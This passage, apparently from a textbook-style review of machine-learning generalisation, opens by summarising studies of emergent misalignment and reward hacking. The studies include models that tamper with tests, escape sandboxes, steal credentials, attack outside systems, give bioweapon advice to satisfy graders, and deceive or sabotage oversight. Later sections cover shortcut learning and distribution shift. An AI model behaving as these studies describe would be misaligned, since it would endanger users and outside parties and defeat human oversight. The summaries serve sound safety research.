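Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe experiments they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer whose code had a security flaw that the answer did not mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. It gave such answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, whereas the original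 GPT-4o gave none. When they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 instead, the rate was about 50%.

As controls, the researchers fine-tuned other models on secure code, and on the same insecure code with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance for a security class. Neither produced similar misconduct, so the effect depended both on the flaws in the code and on whether the user had asked for them.

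Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misconduct than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused it, even though the model received only a score for each answer and no examples to imitate.

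These researchers chose the bad behaviour their models learned, but models can also learn bad behaviour from a flawed reward. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes agents that write the expected test results directly into their code or tamper with the tests, sometimes despite instructions not to.

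In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied how such training affects other behaviour by training a large model on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to find an answer key. It also gave advice on building bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

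However, the trained model appeared harmless where there was no clear grader. It misbehaved in many ways, but only when there was a score to gain. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had found something similar in a smaller experiment. Reward hacking on real programming tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to general malice. Both results resemble CoinRun more than the insecure-code experiment, because a goal learned in training carries over to new situations. But comparing the trained model with the starting model cannot separate the effect of cheating from the effect of so much reinforcement learning. To separate them, the researchers would need a model trained equally long on tasks it could not cheat on.

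### Why a narrow lesson might spread

The 6,000 programming examples fit at least two rules: put flaws into code, or behave like a malicious character in general. The training data contain no harmless answers to ordinary questions that would rule out the second, so this is another case of underspecification. Underspecification alone does not explain why training would favour the broader rule.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose that the model had already learned to represent such characters from its original training text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to look for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. This is causal evidence,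 like the swapped side markers in the X-ray study. The explanation also fits the control in which the user asks for insecure code, since a helpful character would write it on request.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found signs that the effect depends on the model's state before fine-tuning. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how harmful its answer would be afterwards. The misconduct was broad but varied from question to question.

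Safety training does not seem to be necessary for the effect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found it in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, and Betley and colleagues found it in a model that had only learned to continue text. The question is still open, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that compares each harmful fine-tuning dataset with a matched harmless one.

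### How broad is the effect?

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. The researchers subtracted the change that secure code caused, to exclude damage that any fine-tuning would do. The two models with a consistent effect had 235 and 671 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more affected. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that GPT-4o's rate of 20% came from eight questions the original team had chosen for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

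The result for the open models applies mainly to insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced the effect with risky financial advice in a model of only 14 billion parameters. So smaller models may be less affected by flawed code but still be vulnerable to other bad data.

Schreiber and Goldstein also argue that the misconduct comes from training for too long. In five of the seven affected runs, they could stop training before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the skill at the trained task. Betley and colleagues are more sceptical about early stopping, because the trained skill kept improving after the misconduct began. Stopping early may also hide the problem instead of preventing it. One of Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped models behaved like the fully trained one when given prompts designed to provoke misconduct.

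Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suppressed the effect completely with 200 harmless examples. Rao and colleagues saw a similarly fast recovery after about 40 examples of safe financial advice, and their model stayed harmless even when they trained it on bad advice again. But their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could make the model harmful again. The difference in length was an artifact in the training data that made the remedy look stronger than it was, so other studies of recovery should also control for length.

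### When the labeller makes the mistake

Bad advice written for an experiment is an extreme case of systematically wrong labels. Ordinary labellers also make mistakes, and it matters whether they make the same ones. If five people each misjudge 20% of examples independently, their majority vote is wrong on only about 6%. If all five follow the same rule and it is wrong on 20% of examples, the vote is wrong on 20% too, and adding more people who follow the rule does not help. A held-out test will not reveal the problem, because its labels contain the same error. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that people systematically reward answers that flatter or agree with them.

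Models increasingly label the training data for other models. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. A second model fine-tuned on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned, so filtering out the known artifacts had not removed whatever transmitted the misalignment.

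But a student does not always copy its teacher's errors. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a strong pretrained model learns from a weaker model's labels and often becomes more accurate than its teacher. Researchers study this partly because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) worked out when the student also improves on a teacher trained on skewed data, in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*

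The weak teacher learns from a small labelled dataset, in which a proportion *a* of examples belongs to the minority group, such as cows away from their usual pastures. It then labels a large second dataset with a minority proportion *b*, and the strong student learns from these labels. Both models are linear, and each could represent the correct rule. The test data have a minority proportion *t*. In the simplest case, the teacher and the student encode the groups by unrelated features. With many examples for the student, the errors are then proportional to

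- teacher: k + D · (t − a)²
- student: 1 + D · (b − a)²

Here *k* is the number of dimensions the teacher uses for each core feature, and *D* measures how far apart the two groups lie in the teacher's features. The following table uses k = 2, D = 25 and a test set with equal groups:

| Minority in labelled data | Minority in student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 7.1 | 1.0 |
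| 5% | 50% | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.0 | 6.1 |

Surprisingly, a student with a skewed teacher does best when trained on equally skewed data. The teacher is most reliable on the mixture it was trained on, just as a fitted line is most reliable near the average of the points used to fit it. A student that cannot represent the teacher's group feature learns the teacher's average behaviour on the student's own dataset. If both datasets have the same mixture, the student copies the teacher where the teacher is most accurate.

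But if the student encodes the groups exactly as the teacher does, the second term of its error becomes D · (t − a)², the same as the teacher's, whatever data the student learns from. The student therefore inherits all of the error that the skewed data caused in the teacher.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on Waterbirds and three other image datasets, with five pretrained models as teachers and students. When the teacher's data were skewed, students improved on their teachers if the students' data were equally skewed, and improved less as the students' data became more balanced. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, the student also did best with balanced data.

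They also propose a remedy that needs no group labels. After the usual training, they train the student again on only the examples it is most confident about, using a loss less sensitive to wrong labels. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher's data are skewed and the student's are balanced, the selection removes many minority examples, which brings the student's mixture closer to the teacher's.

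The theory covers only part of the problem of mistaken labellers. Its teacher makes errors because it has few, noisy labels, and doubling the number of labels would halve the error in each row of the table. But if people always prefer the flattering answer, their labels are systematically biased, and the teacher won't learn the correct rule however many labels it gets.

### Breaking, spreading or not being learned

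A wrong behaviour *breaks* when it depends on a link that changes, as the coin's position did. The agent's running carried over well to the new levels, so it missed the coins. Researchers therefore have to measure the behaviour separately from its success. The break is easy to notice if someone counts the coins, but a reward model biased toward long answers will keep giving them high scores.

The behaviour *spreads* when training strengthens something general that the model can apply elsewhere, and nothing in the data limits it to the original task. How far it spreads depends partly on how closely the new situation resembles the training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on number sequences from a model they had told to be evil, and the misconduct was strongest when questions had the same format as the training data. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also misbehaved more often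 when asked to answer in the form of program code, including some that had seemed harmless before. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three common countermeasures reduced the misconduct but left some of it tied to particular contexts, including harmless ones. Ordinary test questions can miss misconduct that depends on context in this way.

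The model may also not learn the error. This is likely when labelling mistakes are random and many correct labels outweigh them, or when the training data include enough situations where the wrong behaviour fails, such as CoinRun levels with the coin moved. A student may avoid its teacher's error if its own features cannot easily express the error and its data have a similar mixture of groups. If all the labellers share the error, developers need labels from someone who does not.

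## Many datasets at once: does test accuracy predict accuracy elsewhere?

The failures described so far are selected examples, so we can't use them to estimate how common such failures are. To study that, researchers train many models on the same data and test each one on held-out examples and on shifted data, such as images from another hospital or a later year. They then plot each model as a point, with held-out accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted-data accuracy on the vertical axis.

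The points rise from left to right if models with higher held-out accuracy also do better elsewhere, but they can fall if that accuracy comes from a shortcut. In the melanoma example, the border rule scores 90% both on held-out photographs and on photographs where the link between tint and label is reversed. The tint rule scores 95% on the first set and 5% on the second, so its point is further right but much lower.

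A rising line does not prove that the models avoid shortcuts. Suppose every model follows the tint on a random half of the photographs and the border on the rest, and the models differ only in how often they judge the border correctly:

| Border judged correctly | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy with the tint reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87.5% | 42.5% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 47.5% |
| 100% | 97.5% | 52.5% |

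These points form a perfect rising line, yet every model loses 45 percentage points of accuracy. The slope shows whether models with higher held-out accuracy also have higher accuracy elsewhere. The distance of each point below the diagonal, where both accuracies are equal, shows how much accuracy that model loses.

### Nearly straight lines

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, made such plots with more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They put both accuracies on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so differences near 100% count for more. The table gives R², the proportion of the variation that a straight line explains:

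| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | A newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A newly collected version | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, animal photographs (pretrained models) | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam (models without pretraining) | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

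Miller and colleagues also offer a simplified theory. Two classes form round clouds of points in *d* dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with the one a given classifier uses, and the overlap shrinks as 1/√d. Therefore

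probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) · probit(held-out accuracy).

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, one classifier's accuracy falls from 84.1% on held-out data to 75.8%, and another's falls from 97.7% to 91.9%. All linear classifiers lie near the same line.

The relation depends on the assumption that the shift has a random direction. New lamps would violate it because they would shift the melanoma photographs along the tint, which the tint rule uses. The researchers acknowledge that the relation can fail when someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the models.

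They conclude that where the line holds, a developer who picks the model with the best held-out accuracy also picks the best one for the shifted data. They reject the advice to work only on held-out accuracy, because some shifts produced no line.

### Equal scores, different models

One exception was Camelyon17, the collection of lymph-node tiles from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on held-out data had anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accuracy at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

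*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* shows that such a spread can arise even when the method is the same. The researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. Held-out accuracy was almost identical, at 75.9% with a spread of about 0.1 points. But the networks behaved differently in stress tests, which use altered or newly collected images to probe what a model has learned. The researchers also found such variation in models for medical images, language and patient records.

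Identically trained models fail in different ways, which shows that several rules fit the training data and that chance determines which shortcut a model learns. One model passing an external test therefore doesn't guarantee that another trained the same way will pass.

Many genetic variants are nearly interchangeable within one population because people tend to inherit them together. In the paper's genetic example, the researchers built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each with a different choice among such variants. All did about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but their errors varied far more on the other participants. The rank correlation between the models' results on the two groups was only 0.135, so the British results were almost no help in choosing a model for the others.

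Epidemic forecasts show why good data may not be enough to choose between models. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 per day with β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs of values fit the early case numbers equally well, but in the standard model the first predicts a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second a peak of about 5%.

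### When the line turns downwards

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at Camelyon17. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks that differed in pretraining seed, using ten new seeds for each network and one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the classifiers with higher held-out accuracy did worse at the new hospital.

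The differences in held-out accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. Held-out accuracy varied much more among these classifiers. As it increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell, which suggests that the classifiers eventually fit the peculiarities of the training hospitals.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this reversal because of the models they compared. When they plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical band and the reversal was no longer visible. They found reversals of varying strength in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. They infer that developers who select models by held-out accuracy can miss those that work best elsewhere. However, the clearest reversal on Camelyon17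 involves classifiers trained to differ from one another. It shows that a trade-off exists, but ordinary training may produce only a small part of it.

Wrong labels can also reverse the relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images from a dataset in which other researchers had planted a shortcut by linking the region to the label. With correct labels, accuracy elsewhere still rose with test accuracy, so the shortcut alone did not reverse the relation. With label noise added at a probability of 0.5, accuracy elsewhere fell as test accuracy rose, but only among networks that fit every training label. Among networks that stopped training earlier or had stronger penalties, the relation was still positive but weaker.

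To memorise wrong labels, a model has to use features that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose a classifier gives 400 such features a weight of 0.01 each, and a photograph has a margin of 1. If the features vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, together they change the score by only about 0.01 · √400 = 0.2, so the answer rarely changes. But if new equipment shifts each feature by 0.5 in the direction that reduces the margin, the changes add up to 400 · 0.01 · 0.5 = 2, and the answer flips. With 100 such features, the total would be 0.5, which is too small to flip the answer.

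Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their proof assumes that the shift, on average, pushes the model away from the correct answer, which they consider likely for at least some examples. A larger dataset with the same proportion of wrong labels contains more errors to memorise, so in their simulations, adding examples lowered accuracy on shifted data even though it raised held-out accuracy.

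### What benchmarks and averages can hide

The rising lines may partly reflect which shifts researchers chose to test. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a spurious feature. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the shifted data no longer rises with test accuracy. Most of the leading datasets the team examined still showed a rising line, so the team considers them unsuitable for testing robustness to shortcuts.

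Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the argument with chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs, a shortcut that can also work at other hospitals. The researchers recommend benchmarks where higher test accuracy doesn't go with higher accuracy elsewhere. These are better for comparing remedies, but they can't be used to estimate how common shortcut failures are, because choosing datasets this way favours those where failures occur. The datasets where the two accuracies do rise together aren't a random sample of real uses either.

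Even within one dataset, an average can hide a reversal. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. An algorithm then searched for a subset on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. The researchers checked each subset on models that the search had not used. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

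| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one of two test hospitals | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings and drawings) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

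For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the shifted images and −0.60 in the subset. The proportion of X-rays without a finding was nearly the same in both, so the search had not just selected images with one label. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets. When the search and the check used different types of network, the reversal weakened but did not disappear.

These shares probably overstate how many examples are affected, because a correlation shows the direction of a relation but not its size. If better models do worse on 1,000 X-rays and all models classify another 54,000 correctly, the correlation over all 55,000 will be about as negative as over the 1,000. So the chest X-ray result does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of patients.

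Mislabelled images could also cause a reversal, since a better model predicts the wrong label less often. As evidence against this explanation, the researchers report that the correlation was close to zero for the images that models misclassified most often. The evidence supports the conference abstract's cautious wording, that the rising line "can be" an artifact of averaging, better than the preprint's wording, that it "is often" one.

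One objection is that a correlation that improves accuracy across the whole shifted dataset is not really spurious. The researchers reply that relying on it can still harm the people for whom it doesn't hold. The plots are compatible with both points. Held-out accuracy can often be used to pick the model that will make the fewest errors overall, but it does not show which model is safest for a particular group of patients.

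### Looking for links that hold in every source

Differences between sources might reveal the shortcut when held-out accuracy cannot. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes keeping only features whose link with the label is the same in every source. Formally, it looks for a representation Φ, which converts inputs into features, such that a single classifier w minimizes the error on those features in every source.

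Suppose the tint agrees with the label in 90% of one hospital's photographs and 80% of another's, while the border agrees in 75% at both. Each hospital has as many melanomas as harmless moles. Ordinary training on both would favour the tint, which is right 85% of the time. But a blue photograph has a 90% chance of showing a melanoma at one hospital and an 80% chance at the other, so no single estimate based on the tint is best at both. An irregular border means a 75% chance of melanoma at either hospital. The method would therefore choose the border, even though this lowers held-out accuracy at these hospitals by ten points. At a third hospital, where the border still agrees with the label in 75% of photographs but the tint agrees in only 10%, a classifier using the border would be right 75% of the time instead of 10%.

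But the method would not reject the tint in the original melanoma example. All the northern photographs are blue and none of the southern ones are, so a single rule that gives blue photographs a 95% chance of melanoma and the rest 5% makes the best possible use of the tint at both hospitals. The method could detect a difference between the hospitals only if some photographs from each had the same tint. The earlier comparison within each hospital would still work.

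In theory, the method can also require many sources. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, for linear models, the number of sources must grow in proportion to the number of spurious features, because each source adds roughly one equation that the weights on those features must satisfy. With 100 spurious features and 20 hospitals, there are 100 unknown weights but only 20 equations, so some weighted combination of the features will look equally reliable at all 20 hospitals. The earlier coincidence formula gave a more optimistic result because it covered only individual hospital habits, not weighted combinations of them.

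Having enough sources does not guarantee success either. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple two-feature problem in which two sources are enough to identify the right rule, but a simplified version of invariant risk minimization still fails because it accepts rules that are not invariant. Other methods try to make features look alike across sources, but *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) finds that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for good results on new sources.

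### Ordinary training is hard to beat

Many methods train a model on data from several sources so that it will work on a new one, a task known as domain generalisation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for these methods with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing a model's settings. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, matched the best results across all the datasets.

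In practice, developers must choose a method's settings without data from the new source. If researchers use the test source to choose settings, they rely on information that developers would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

Later comparisons have not clearly changed the result. Salaudeen and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that several studies found no special method that consistently beats ordinary training on DomainBed or WILDS. WILDS is a collection of real-world shifts that includes Camelyon17 and FMoW.

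The special methods may still be able to remove shortcuts. If the shortcut works in the test data, removing it won't improve accuracy and may reduce it. On Waterbirds, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer for the worst group, group-based remedies helped a great deal. Pretraining may also hide differences between methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that much of the accuracy on the new source may come from ImageNet pretraining, especially when that source resembles ImageNet. The comparison would then be a poor measure of what the methods learned from the training sources.

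### More examples or more sources?

The formula for effective sample size gives a rough idea of what each would contribute. With an intracluster correlation of 0.05, as assumed earlier for the hospitals, it gives:

| Hospitals | Photographs in total | Equivalent independent photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 29 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 40 |
| 20 | 100 | 83 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 398 |

One hundred photographs from 20 hospitals give about twice as much information as 100,000 from two. The formula measures how precisely one can estimate an average, not how accurate a model will be, and a network may need thousands of photographs to learn what a melanoma looks like. But it shows why adding photographs from the same two hospitals soon stops helping with differences between hospitals.

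Experiments that varied the number of training examples partly support this. Miller and colleagues trained models on between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10's training images. More images from the same source raised accuracy on both tests but left the models on the same line, so the drop in accuracy between the tests was no smaller for a given held-out accuracy. Data from a different source sometimes changed the relation. On iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the wildlife photographs. The researchers suspect that ImageNet's more varied camera angles helped. On CIFAR-10 and FMoW, pretrained models stayed on the same line as models without pretraining.

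*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) varied the sources in a task with coloured handwritten digits. Colour was linked to the label with a strength of 90% and 80% in two of the original sources, and the link was reversed in the third. Models did well on the first two and poorly on the third. Adding a source with the usual link, at 70%, left a large gap between the worst and typical results. Adding one with a reversed link, at 80%, made the gap much smaller. Both changes added one source, so the number of sources can't explain the difference.

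None of these experiments varied the number of examples and the number of sources independently, so they don't show how many more examples would help as much as one more source. They do suggest which source to add. If two hospitals have the same lamps and referral pattern, a third like them would mostly add examples. A hospital where the blue lamps are in the screening clinic would add photographs that contradict the shortcut.
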